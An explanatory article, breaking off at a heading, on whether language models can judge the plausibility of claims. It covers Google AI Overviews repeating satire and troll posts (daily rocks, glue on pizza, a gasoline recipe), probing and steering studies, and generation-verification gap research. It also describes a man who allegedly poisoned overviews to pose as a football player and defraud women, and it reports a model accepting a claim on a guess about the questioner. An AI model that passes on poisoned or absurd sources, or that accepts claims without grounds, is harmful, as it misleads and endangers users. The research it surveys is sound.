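# Whether AI models can judge the plausibility of their own outputs

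## The advice to eat rocks, and how an AI search answer is made

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Engineers train them on enormous amounts of writing to predict the next piece of text, and then train them further to answer people. Their answers are fluent and mostly sensible, but occasionally a model says something any adult would recognise as absurd, in the same tone as everything else. Researchers and critics disagree about whether the model itself can recognise that such a claim is implausible. Plausibility is how well a claim fits what people generally know about the world, whether or not it is true. For example, a stranger's claim to be a professional footballer is plausible, though usually false. Nobody needs to look up the claim that people should eat stones to know that it is implausible.

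That second claim is a real example. In May 2024 Google's search engine recommended a daily rock.

### Rocks and glue

On 14 May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to all its users in the United States. An AI Overview is a short answer that a language model writes and Google places above the usual list of links. Reid (2024), the head of Google's search business, promised in *Generative AI in Search* that a custom version of Gemini, the company's family of language models, would "take the legwork out of searching". About a week later, Quartz reported, users were sharing screenshots of strange and in some cases dangerous answers.

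The most famous one came from the question "How many rocks should I eat?" According to the overview, geologists recommend at least one small rock per day. A reporter who tried a similar search also got a reason, quoted in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024): "Eating the right rocks can be good for you because they contain minerals".

The advice came from The Onion, an American satirical newspaper. In its story, geologists at Berkeley say the average American diet lacks sediment and prescribe "a single serving of pebbles, geodes, or gravel" with a meal. They suggest hiding the stones in peanut butter or ice cream, and the story ends with several overzealous readers in hospital after trying to eat boulders. The overview listed ResFrac, a company that makes geological software, as its source. ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021)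 reproduces the joke because The Onion had illustrated it with a photograph of a geophysicist who advises the company. In May 2024 ResFrac added a note to the page welcoming "our AI visitors".

In another well-known case, users who asked how to keep cheese from sliding off pizza read that they could mix about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced this to a post that a user of the discussion site Reddit had written eleven years earlier. (Google pays Reddit that sum each year for access to its content.) BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* mentions a third case, in which a reporter asked whether gasoline would cook spaghetti faster. The answer began with "no" but went on to give a recipe for a spicy spaghetti dish made with gasoline. The "no" may have come from something the model had learned about gasoline or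 from a web page, but it did not prevent the model from giving the recipe.

Some screenshots from those weeks are poor evidence. Live Science's *Google's AI tells users to add glue to their pizza* described an answer that appeared to suggest that a user who felt depressed jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Google later said that many of the screenshots were fake and that the overviews on depression, smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars had never appeared, but it did not dispute the ones about eating rocks or putting glue on pizza.

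### From a question to a summary

A language model answers using stored knowledge, which it learned in training and can use without a source, and the context, which is all the text it has at that moment. The context includes the model's instructions, the user's question, any documents the system has supplied, and the part of the answer already written. The model uses the context to compute how likely each possible next piece of text is. The system picks a piece and adds it to the context, and the process repeats. This process does not require a separate step in which the model checks whether the finished sentence is true.

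Stored knowledge goes out of date and is patchy on rare subjects. To make up for this, developers add retrieval, which means fetching web pages or other documents and placing them in the context so that the answer can draw on them. In 2024 a Google spokesperson would not confirm to reporters that AI Overviews worked this way. Google now openly describes the technique in a 2026 guide for website owners, using its usual names, "retrieval-augmented generation" and "grounding".

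An overview takes shape in roughly this order:

1. A user types a query, and Google's systems decide whether to show an overview at all. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), they do so where a written answer adds something to the ordinary results and where confidence in its quality is high.
2. The model generates further searches related to the original one. Google's example is a query about a lawn full of weeds, which might lead to searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.
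3. The ordinary search ranking systems fetch pages that match these queries.
4. Text from the pages goes into the model's context together with the question.
5. The model writes a summary, and the system attaches links to the pages that support it.

Whether Google shows an AI overview at all depends heavily on how the query is phrased. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports the results of sending Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all the queries, 64.7% of those phrased as questions, and 84.3% of those that began with "how". "How many rocks should I eat?" belongs to this last group, which brought up overviews most often.

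The rock answer started to go wrong at the third step. Serious pages about geology or diet don't discuss eating rocks, but ResFrac's page matched the question almost perfectly. Discussing the glue answer in MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's AI Overviews gets things wrong*, Chirag Shah, who studies online search at the University of Washington, said that "just because it's relevant doesn't mean it's right" and that the part of the process that generates the text "doesn't question that". Once ResFrac's page was in the context, the model's task was to summarise it as an answer to the question.

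Some newer systems add a stage by using a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. In that working, the model can consider where a page comes from, or whether anybody could digest gravel. Google brought more of this into search in March 2025 with AI Mode, which began as an optional experiment and handles harder questions and follow-up questions. The company said that it trained the AI Mode model with rewards for statements that are likely to be accurate and that the retrieved material also supports. These two goals coincide for most questions, but they conflict for the rock question because the most relevant page supported a false statement.

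### Google's explanation and its repairs

Google explained the errors in *AI Overviews*, a blog post that Reid published on 30 May 2024. According to the post, practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and hardly any web page took the question seriously. Search engineers call this a data void. The available material was satire, which the software firm had republished, so the overview, in Google's words, "faithfully linked to one of the only websites that tackled the question". Google attributed the glue advice to sarcastic or trolling content on discussion forums, and conceded that in a small number of cases the system had misread what a page meant. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, found such a case. When she asked how many Muslim presidents the United States had had, the overview named Barack Obama, drawing on an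 academic book chapter whose title posed the idea as a question.

This convincingly explains how the joke reached the model, but not why the model passed it on. A person who searched for the same thing and found only that page, with its cobblestones and ice cream, would conclude that it was a joke and that people should eat no rocks. The design is probably part of the reason. Google built AI Overviews to show only information that top web results support, and says this is why they seldom "hallucinate", or make things up. The model copied the rock advice from a source rather than making it up, so this safeguard let the error in. ResFrac's note on its page treats the episode as a lesson about how language models are trained. Google's account suggests that the problem was instead in the context, since the system had fetched the page and linked to it.

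Google reported more than a dozen technical changes and listed some of them. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries that should not get an overview, reduced the use of satire and humour, and limited the use of forum posts where they might mislead. It also tightened the conditions for showing overviews, with extra care on health. The listed changes govern which questions get an overview or which pages feed it, and none has the model assess its own advice before giving it. Suzan Verberne, who works on natural language processing at Leiden University, came closer to that when she proposed in MIT Technology Review that the model be instructed to assess the quality of a retrieved document before it answers.

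Google's statistics from the time give little indication of how common absurd answers were. Google's post reports content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an overview, but that figure counts harmful, obscene or similar content, and an absurd answer may not break the policy. Outside measurements of the repairs are no more reliable. The marketing firm BrightEdge estimated that overviews fell from 84% of search results to 15%, but Google disputed the data, as Roytburg reported. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback*, published while the story was still new, noted that Google had already stopped giving the rock advice.

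In June 2024, a developer named Colin McMillen searched for how much glue to add to pizza, and the AI overview again recommended adding it. According to 9to5Google, the overview now drew on news articles about the original mistake, including one from Business Insider. The Verge, a technology news site, got the same result, and soon afterwards overviews stopped appearing for that query. This error is more telling than the first, which came from a Reddit joke with no label on it. The news articles were about how bad the advice was, but the system extracted the quantity of glue and missed that point. A satire filter would have correctly let the articles through, since they were ordinary journalism.

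### Odd queries in late 2026

The product has changed a good deal since then. On 12 November 2026, Stein (2026) announced in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* that Google was bringing a new model to search worldwide. According to Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, the model is now the default in AI Mode and also handles the hardest questions that AI Overviews receive. Google promises that it will understand complicated questions and typing errors better, and that answers will draw on a wider range of websites.

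In 2024 the plan was to show no overview for nonsensical queries, but by October 2026 some of them got one. For *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, Schwartz (2026) typed in a meaningless string and got an overview with the message that it "might have been a typo or random keyboard input" and an invitation to ask another question. This is a sensible response and a kind of check on the query, but a much easier one than the rocks query would need, because "How many rocks should I eat?" is a well-formed English question.

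Other odd queries went wrong in 2026 because the system misread what the user wanted. In May, when people looked up the word "disregard" or "ignore", the overview treated the word as an order instead of defining it. Google acknowledged the fault to Android Authority and said that a fix was on the way (*Google's AI Overviews are so confused*, 2026). In June, a user who searched for the phrase "you mean a lot to me" got a friendly reply in place of search results (Mehta, 2026, *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*). These mistakes show that the system can still misjudge a query badly, but they do not involve the plausibility of a claim.

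Bad pages also still get through. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an FBI case in which an Oregon man allegedly got AI Overviews to describe him as a professional American football player. He and a partner are accused of taking $1.3 million from dozens of women. The model would have needed better sources to catch this falsehood, because the claim that a man plays professional football is not absurd.

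The best measurement of the current product concerns faithfulness to sources. Xu and colleagues broke 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and used another language model to compare each claim with the pages that the overview cited. They found no adequate support for 11.0% of the claims. For 4.1%, the cited pages contradicted the claim or conflicted with one another, and for the other 7.0%, the text that the researchers could collect did not address the claim. A claim got the top grade if a cited page directly supported it, whether or not the claim was plausible. The advice to eat one small rock per day, with its link to ResFrac, would therefore have passed.

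### Several abilities in one question

People who ask whether a language model can tell that eating rocks is absurd may be asking about any of several abilities, and a model could have some without the others.

- **Representing plausibility.** The numbers that a model computes as it reads might differ systematically between sensible claims and absurd ones. A search answer cannot settle this, because a model could register the difference and still write the sentence.
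- **Judging on request.** Someone can ask a model outright whether a daily rock is good advice. Nothing in Google's description of the 2024 system indicates that it put this question to the model before showing the answer.
- **Checking unprompted.** A model that is busy with another task, such as summarising a page, would have to question the page, or the user's question, without an instruction to do so. The rock answer is a plain failure of this kind, and experiments with unreliable sources test how general it is.
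- **Judging one's own answer.** A model may have to find fault with a statement that it has just produced, sometimes one that it invented with no source at all.

The rock answer is weak evidence on the last of these. The model wrote the sentence, but the claim came from The Onion and appeared with a link to the website of a real company in the rock business.

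## What plausibility is, and whether models represent it

Psychologists who study reading need sentences whose plausibility they can control. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to the whole situation a sentence describes. If someone catches a soccer ball by hand on a soccer field, a goalkeeper is clearly plausible, a referee somewhat plausible, a hockey player somewhat implausible and a ballerina clearly implausible. The oddness comes from the combination, since neither ballerinas nor soccer balls are odd in themselves. Eight psycholinguistics students rated 120 such sentences. Their average ratings followed the intended order, but they disagreed most over the somewhat implausible sentences, and even the best language model classified only 57% of those correctly.

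A plausible claim can be false, like the one about the professional footballer, and some odd claims are true. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) uses the word more strictly, counting every event that has happened as plausible, along with many that never happen. That sense suits a researcher who already knows which events happened. Someone reading a search answer does not yet know whether the claim is true, and can only compare it with common knowledge.

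Plausibility also differs from typicality, which is how usual an event is. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, borrow an example from an older psychology experiment. A camper who has forgotten her pillow makes one by filling an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water. Hardly anyone stuffs a sweater with leaves, but it would work, and people rated it as clearly more sensible than water. Michaelov and colleagues argue that language models need to make this distinction because people will use them in unusual situations, including medical ones.

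### Four categories

Many experiments sort events into four categories. For *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 sets of phrases that begin the same way and end differently, and asked 149 people to label the phrases. Participants saw "nonsense" instead of "inconceivable".

| Category | Meaning | "Chilling a drink using..." | "Baking a cake inside..." | Answers that matched the researchers' label |
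|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Possible and commonplace | ice | an oven | 96% |
| Improbable | Possible but unusual | snow | an air fryer | 55% |
| Impossible | Breaks a law of nature | fire | a freezer | 63% |
| Inconceivable | Makes no sense in any world | yesterday | a sigh | 83% |

Most mismatched answers were in a neighbouring category. People called the improbable events probable in 36% of answers, and the impossible ones nonsense in 24%. A separate group of 50 people rated how likely each event was on a scale from 0 to 100, giving averages of 92 for probable events, 46 for improbable ones, 5 for impossible ones and 4 for inconceivable ones. People can tell impossible events from inconceivable ones although they consider both about equally unlikely, which suggests that they use something besides likelihood.

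### Are rocks food?

A person can swallow a pebble, so under these definitions eating a small rock every day is improbable rather than impossible, like chilling a drink with snow. The absurd part is the claim that it is good for people and that geologists recommend it. To see that, a judge has to know more than whether the event could happen. It also has to know what stones do to teeth and stomachs, and that geologists do not give dietary advice.

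A simple rule, "rocks are not food", would catch the Google answer, but it fails on several ordinary cases:

- **Salt.** Table salt is a mineral, and rock salt is a rock that people mine, grind and put on their dinner.
- **Clay.** Some people eat clay, a practice known as geophagy. A claim that they do so is true, although advice to copy them may be bad.
- **Chalk.** Chalk is a soft limestone that consists mostly of calcium carbonate, and many antacid tablets contain the same compound in a purified and measured form.

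Somebody could add exceptions to the rule for things that dissolve, small doses and medical uses, but these would soon amount to the general knowledge about bodies and materials that the rule was supposed to replace. The overview's reason for its advice, that the right rocks "contain minerals", sounds half sensible because people do need some minerals.

A blunt rule that accepted only typical claims would also produce false alarms, rejecting sound answers such as a recipe that calls for rock salt. People often search for things because they are unusual, so the rule would block much of what they want to know. A useful judge of plausibility has to accept unusual but true claims and still reject absurd ones.

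### How likely a sentence is

Researchers cannot directly observe how plausible a model finds a claim. The easiest thing to measure is sentence probability, which is how likely the model finds a string of words as text. It is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the successive pieces of text, though researchers usually add up the logarithms instead:

log P(sentence) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + log P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + ...

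Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the successive pieces, and the bar means "given".

Implausibility lowers this number, but so do long sentences, rare words and bad grammar. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave even lower probabilities to sentences with odd meanings than to ungrammatical ones, so a low score does not show what is wrong with a sentence. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) also points out that how often people write about an event is a poor guide to how often it happens.

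A sensible sentence can also be improbable because it has many alternatives. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) compares nine models with earlier experiments on human reading. In one experiment, people read that Mary is a surprising person, and then that she is digging a hole with either a fork or a shovel. They tended to find "fork" easier to process. The models gave "fork" a higher probability after "surprising" than after "boring", but they still found "shovel" more likely. The researchers explain that countless odd tools would suit a surprising person, so the probability is divided among them and none becomes more likely than "shovel".

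To cancel some of these influences, experimenters compare sentences that differ in only one word or that use the same words in a different order. In these comparisons, probability does carry information about plausibility. Hu and colleagues measured the probability that five models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families gave to the endings of their phrases, and the average fell in the expected order, from probable to inconceivable. A much simpler program that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text could not separate the four categories, so the language models had evidently learned more than which words occur together.

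### Impossible and merely unlikely events

Much of this work started from a study by Kauf and colleagues, who tested whether five models released between 2018 and 2023 gave the sensible sentence in a pair a higher probability than the odd one. All five were base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to answer people. In the main test, the researchers made the odd sentence by swapping the two participants. Some swaps produced an impossible event ("The teacher bought the laptop" became "The laptop bought the teacher"), and others produced an unlikely one ("The nanny tutored the boy" became "The boy tutored the nanny").

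The models got 93% to 98% of the impossible pairs right, but only 74% to 84% of the unlikely ones. People scored 100% and 95%. The human scores are slightly inflated, because they come from averaged ratings and the researchers dropped participants who did not clearly rate the possible events above the impossible ones. Even so, the gap between the two kinds of pair was much wider for the models than for people.

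A model could solve the laptop pairs with the rule that objects do not buy things. To test how much this rule helped, Kauf and colleagues used another set of pairs in which a person acts on a thing in both sentences, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". Accuracy was 86% to 93%, between the two earlier results. The distinction between living things and objects therefore helped the models, but they had also learned something about what actors usually win.

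This knowledge depended heavily on wording. The models' scores for sentences that meant the same thing, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer", correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56, while people's ratings correlated at 0.90. Four of the five models also scored a tour guide chasing a lion as more likely than a lion chasing a tour guide, possibly because the test sentence hyphenated "tour-guide".

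Despite these faults, sentence probability was for a while the better measure. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues, 2024) found that sentence probability tracked plausibility more reliably than models' answers to direct questions about it.

### Words that belong together

In most of these comparisons, the sensible sentence was also the typical one, and its words usually belonged to the same subject, so a model could have done well by relying on which words go together. To separate these cues, Michaelov and colleagues used sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the...", with endings that were possible or impossible, typical or unusual, and related or unrelated to the topic. They then tested base models from ten families on 154 pairs of English sentences, where guessing would be right half the time.

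| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Pairs in which models found the possible sentence more likely |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 95% to 100% |
| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 86% to 98% |
| patient (unusual, related) | medication (related) | 69% to 79% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 68% to 85% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | medication (related) | 17% to 43% |

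In the hardest comparison, every model did worse than chance. For example, the models tended to assign a higher probability to "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to the same sentence ending in "the explorer". An explorer is a person and could issue a ticket, but "brake" is more closely related to "car". A model that had no information about the difference would score at chance, so a score as low as 17% means that the connection between the words outweighed whatever the model had learned about who can issue a ticket.

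Larger models had the same problem. Michaelov and colleagues tracked ten Pythia models during training, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models improved at the other comparisons but never did meaningfully better than chance on this one. In Google's Gemma family, a newer model with 9 billion parameters scored 17%, while an older one with 7 billion scored 41%.

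These results cover only base models and one kind of impossibility, in which an object does something that only a living thing can do. Favoring related words is also reasonable for a program that predicts text, because people generally stay on topic. But it makes sentence probability a poor safeguard against the rock advice, since "geologists", "rocks" and "minerals" are closely related words.

### Looking inside the model

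The probabilities are the end product of a long computation, and a model may register a distinction along the way that its predictions obscure. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the four categories in the computation itself. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers used these numbers to construct what they call modal difference vectors. For probable and impossible events, the method works as follows:

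1. Take a pair of sentences from the set by Hu and colleagues, such as "Someone baked a cake inside an oven." and "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer."
2. Run the model on each sentence separately and record the activation at the final full stop, in one chosen layer. Call the two lists r⁺ and r⁻.
3. Subtract one from the other, number by number, to get r⁺ − r⁻. This removes much of what the sentences share, such as the cake.
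4. Average these differences over all the pairs. Peculiarities of freezers and ovens largely cancel out, and the result, v, is a direction that runs from impossible towards probable.

To classify a new pair, the researchers computed the dot product r · v for each sentence, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The sentence with the higher total should be the more probable one. They made a separate vector for every pair of categories, and used part of the data to choose the layer and the rest to check the choice.

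They then tried the vectors on sentences from other experiments, including the swapped sentences from Kauf and colleagues, the English sentences that Michaelov and colleagues had used, and biological impossibilities such as a person about to be born with two wings. (Lepori and colleagues class laptops that buy teachers as inconceivable, whereas the earlier papers call such events impossible.) In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories, sometimes by a wide margin. On the sentences with misleading related words, probability was systematically higher for the wrong event, while the vectors reliably identified the possible one. The bad scores that Michaelov and colleagues found therefore reflect the models' predictions more than what the models represent.

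Results for smaller models were mixed. Sentence probability did better than the vectors at separating probable from inconceivable events in these models. No single direction in them seems to have covered inconceivable events as different as a cake baked inside a sigh and a laptop that buys a teacher. The boundary of 2 billion parameters is rough, because the study included only six models below it. Four of those were versions of GPT-2, from 2019, so their age may matter as well as their size.

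The distinctions appeared in the same order whether the researchers compared small models with large ones, early layers with late ones, or early and late stages of training. Models first separated the inconceivable from everything else, then the probable from the impossible, then the probable from the improbable, and finally the improbable from the impossible. Young children also have trouble with this last distinction, which a judge needs in order to accept claims that are odd but true.

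The vectors also captured some of people's uncertainty about borderline events. Lepori and colleagues used three of them to predict what share of people would call an event possible. In an earlier survey, all respondents had said that a person could stay awake for five hours, 53% had said so for five days and 5% for five years. The vectors of one Gemma model gave predictions of 94%, 67% and 25%, while the same model's sentence probabilities gave 59%, 63% and 60%, which hardly distinguish the three cases. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, but the vectors also fitted the human answers better overall.

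### Whether the model uses what it represents

Researchers call this general approach probing. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probes have recovered information missing from a model's predictions, including the right answers to questions the model then answered wrongly. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on anything that follows.

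*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) demonstrates this with a tiny network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its middle layer has three units:

- Unit A holds i + j.
- Unit B holds i + j + k.
- Unit C holds k.

The output is 0 × A + 1 × B + 0 × C. A probe can read i + j perfectly from unit A, but the network would still give the right sum if that unit's value were changed to a million. A plausibility signal in a language model could likewise have no effect on the model's output.

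To address this worry, Lepori and colleagues ran a preliminary test of steering, which means altering a model's activations as it writes to see whether the text changes. They had two small models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), continue the openings of 30 sentences while adding a difference vector, multiplied by 3 or 5, to the activations. They then measured the surprisal of the results, which is higher when the unaltered model assigns the text a lower probability. Surprisal was lowest for the ordinary continuations and rose for those steered towards the improbable, the impossible and the inconceivable, in that order.

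Some of the continuations are convincing. Gemma normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with words like "spoon" and "bottle of milk". It produced "new song" and "video game" when steered towards the impossible, and "smile" when steered towards the inconceivable. Other attempts failed: the Llama model still wrote about someone hitting a ball with a bat when steered towards the inconceivable, and one of Gemma's continuations was a string of stray symbols.

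This is weak evidence that the signal can affect what a model writes. The researchers compared steering only with no intervention, not with adding a random vector of the same size, and any large enough disturbance might make a model's text more surprising. The test also pushed the models towards absurdity, whereas an AI search system would need the signal to reduce absurdity.

A more direct test would remove the signal and see what changes. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes experiments of this type on grammatical properties, in which researchers repeatedly trained probes and deleted the features they found. They concluded that models do not always use the features a probe can detect. An equivalent test for plausibility would delete the direction that separates probable from impossible events and check whether the model then writes more often about impossible events, such as chilling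 a drink with fire. Lepori and colleagues do not report such a test.

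## Judging a claim when asked

In a requested check, someone asks a model to accept or reject a claim. This is a more direct way to find out what the model can tell about the claim than probing or steering. A search company could automate it by sending every finished answer to a model and asking whether the answer makes sense. Because the question already directs the model to the claim, a requested check is the most favourable test of whether a model can use what it knows about the world.

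### Elephants in fridges

Researchers were running competitions on judging plausibility before ChatGPT existed. For *SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020), online workers wrote thousands of pairs of similar sentences, such as "John put a turkey into a fridge" and "John put an elephant into the fridge". Thirty-nine teams entered programs that had to pick the sentence that made no sense. The best program was right 97.0% of the time, compared with 99.1% for people.

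Choosing the more plausible of two sentences is easier than judging one by itself, because a program only has to give the plausible sentence a better score than the implausible one. Judging a single sentence requires a fixed threshold that separates sense from nonsense on every subject. A search engine that checks its answers faces this harder task, since it has one claim and nothing to compare it with.

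Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vera*, built a model for the harder task by further training an existing language model on about 7 million statements labelled correct or incorrect. Many came from multiple-choice tests, where joining a question to a wrong answer gives a false statement. The model, Vera, gives any everyday statement a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a rejection. On commonsense tests similar to its training material but not part of it, Vera reached 82%, compared with 77% for GPT-4 and 61% for ChatGPT. The comparison may be unfair to the two OpenAI models, because the researchers could not see the models' raw probabilities.

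Vera also found mistakes in ChatGPT's writing, such as a claim that a marble would sink in mercury because the marble is less dense. In a preliminary test, it caught 74% of such errors, and 91% of the statements it flagged were wrong. In early 2023, a small specialised judge could spot absurd claims better than the leading chatbots. Most later studies used the general models themselves as judges.

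### The generation-verification gap

Many of these studies compare how well a model produces right answers with how well it tells right answers from wrong ones. The difference is called the generation-verification gap. For example, a model generates when it answers "What is the capital of France?" and verifies when it answers "Is Paris the capital of France?" (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026, *The Future of Facts*). The paper treats this factual gap separately from two others, which exist because solving a hard puzzle takes more computation than checking a solution and because recognising great prose is easier than writing it.

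The factual gap needs a score for each ability. Let q be a question, y* its right answer and ỹ a plausible wrong one. The score for generation is the average probability that the model gives the right answer:

U_G = average of P(y* | q)

The score for verification depends on how often the model has to judge a wrong answer. If α is the share of wrong answers among those that people put to it, then

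U_V = average of [(1 − α) × P(accept | q, y*) + α × P(reject | q, ỹ)]

A model can do well on this score without knowing anything. If only one answer in ten is wrong (α = 0.1), a model that accepts everything scores 0.9. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract what a model would get by always guessing the likelier verdict:

U_V′ = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

In their results, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 accepted 82% of true statements and rejected 64% of false ones on a set of hard factual questions. If half the statements are false, U_V is 0.73 and the corrected score is 0.23, so the model is clearly useful. If one in ten is false, U_V rises to 0.80 but the corrected score falls to −0.10, which means that someone who is right nine times out of ten would make fewer mistakes by ignoring the model's verdicts.

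Test results also depend on which wrong answers are used. Davidson and colleagues remark that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France much more easily than "London". Rejecting "Banana" only requires knowing that capitals are cities, while rejecting "London" requires knowing which city is the capital. Absurd claims are easy to reject in the same way. The rock advice is almost as easy, but slightly harder than "Banana" because people do eat salt and need minerals. Most of the tests in this section use wrong answers more like "London", so they probably understate how well models would reject absurd advice.

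One reason for the gap is that a model has to choose among right answers when it generates but not when it verifies. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming a noble gas. Helium and oganesson are equally correct, but a model rarely says "oganesson" because people rarely do. As with sentence probability, a low probability of generating an answer can mean that the answer is rare rather than wrong.

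Rodriguez and colleagues work out how the two abilities should be related in an ideal reasoner, who never gives an answer that it believes to be wrong unless someone asks for a wrong one:

odds of accepting y = r × P(y | asked for a right answer) / P(y | asked for a wrong answer)

The factor r is close to 1 if a word is equally common in both situations. Suppose a model says "helium" 40% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 0.1% of the time when asked for anything else, and the figures for "oganesson" are 0.2% and 0.0005%. Both ratios are 400, so the rarity of the word cancels out and the two answers look equally good. Language models are not ideal reasoners, but training them to follow this relation brought their two abilities closer together than earlier methods had on tests of coding, instruction-following and knowledge of categories.

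*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a recurring finding in a large literature that verifying an answer is easier than generating one. It also cites an exception from software testing, where models were better at writing a statement of what a program should do than at telling which of several existing statements were correct.

### How a model learns to recognise a fact

To see where the factual gap comes from, Davidson and colleagues used language models to invent 150 facts that could not have been in any model's training data, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then trained eight models on ten rewordings of each fact. They used one model of 3 to 4 billion parameters and one of 11 to 14 billion from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2).

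The training text contained only statements. After each pass through it, the researchers asked the models to name the cure, to confirm the right one and to reject a wrong one. They asked both whether each candidate was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a model could not do well by always saying yes. They also asked whether Hoibalbali cures real diseases such as malaria, in case the models had learned to say yes to any claim containing the word.

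All the models learned to verify answers before they learned to name them. Partway through training, a model could be well above chance at judging the cure but almost never name it. More training usually closed this gap, though not quite for the smaller Phi-4 model. Verification also lasted longer when the researchers went on to train the models on about a thousand sentences of unrelated facts. The ability to name the invented answers collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined slowly and then levelled off, at a higher level in the larger models.

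In the last experiment, the researchers rewrote every training sentence to give a different answer and continued the training. The models then gave the new answer to open questions, but still accepted the old answer as well as the new one when asked to check them. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state, and explain that nothing in the new sentences indicated that the old answer was wrong. Real text has the same shortcoming, because an article about a new record seldom lists the old records that no longer stand.

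Any check requested of a model warrants caution. The model may accept a claim because it has encountered the claim before, even if the claim conflicts with something else it has learned.

### Stock prices, basketball and the lottery

Outsiders cannot control what Google and OpenAI train their models on, so Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on real facts that people write about to very different degrees. They asked about three kinds of facts from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, which get a lot of coverage; scores of NBA basketball games, which get less; and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, which almost nobody discusses for long. The false versions were close to the truth, with index values off by at most 2% and basketball scores off by one to ten points.

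The models could neither state nor recognise the most obscure facts, and could usually do both for recent, well-covered ones. The gap was in between. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score only half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Averages over all three subjects, at the models' low setting for reasoning effort, were as follows:

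| Model | Gave the right answer | Accepted a true statement | Rejected a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |

All these models except Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at accepting true statements than at rejecting false ones, which is the wrong bias for checking search answers. More reasoning did not help. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, GPT 5.4 accepted 90% of true statements, up from 82%, but rejected only 61% of false ones. GPT 5.4 mini rejected fewer false statements, down from 54% to 43%. The larger Gemini models hardly changed.

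Some verdicts had little to do with the claim. The models always judged the statement they were given, although several often declined to answer questions on the same subject. In one printed response about a 2002 lottery draw, the model wrote that it could not look up the numbers, but accepted them because statements in prompts like this are often accurate. That is a guess about the questioner's habits, and it would be a bad one for a system meant to catch mistakes.

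These results also help explain a disagreement in the literature. In 2025 Song and others found no gap for one model family on a standard set of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that those facts were familiar enough for the models to state and recognise them equally well. The fact that people shouldn't eat rocks is surely as familiar, so a gap probably doesn't explain a model's success at checking claims like this one. The model could also have given the right advice if someone had asked an open question without supplying a bad source.

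### Questions that almost nobody can answer

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted to check models' answers to 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Because these questions had no answer key, they developed their checks on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test with known answers, and had the models judge one another's work.

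As the models got stronger, their judgement improved faster than their answers. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model plotted, answered only 20% of the questions correctly but gave the right verdict on 65% of other models' answers. These figures are not directly comparable, because random guessing would give the right verdict half the time but would answer almost no questions correctly. Most of the answers being judged were wrong, so rejecting every answer would have scored higher than 65%.

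The trend is more informative than the gap because it suggests that judgement will keep improving as models get stronger. The trend does not always hold, though, since Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions than o3 but was worse at judging answers.

### Claims about everyday life

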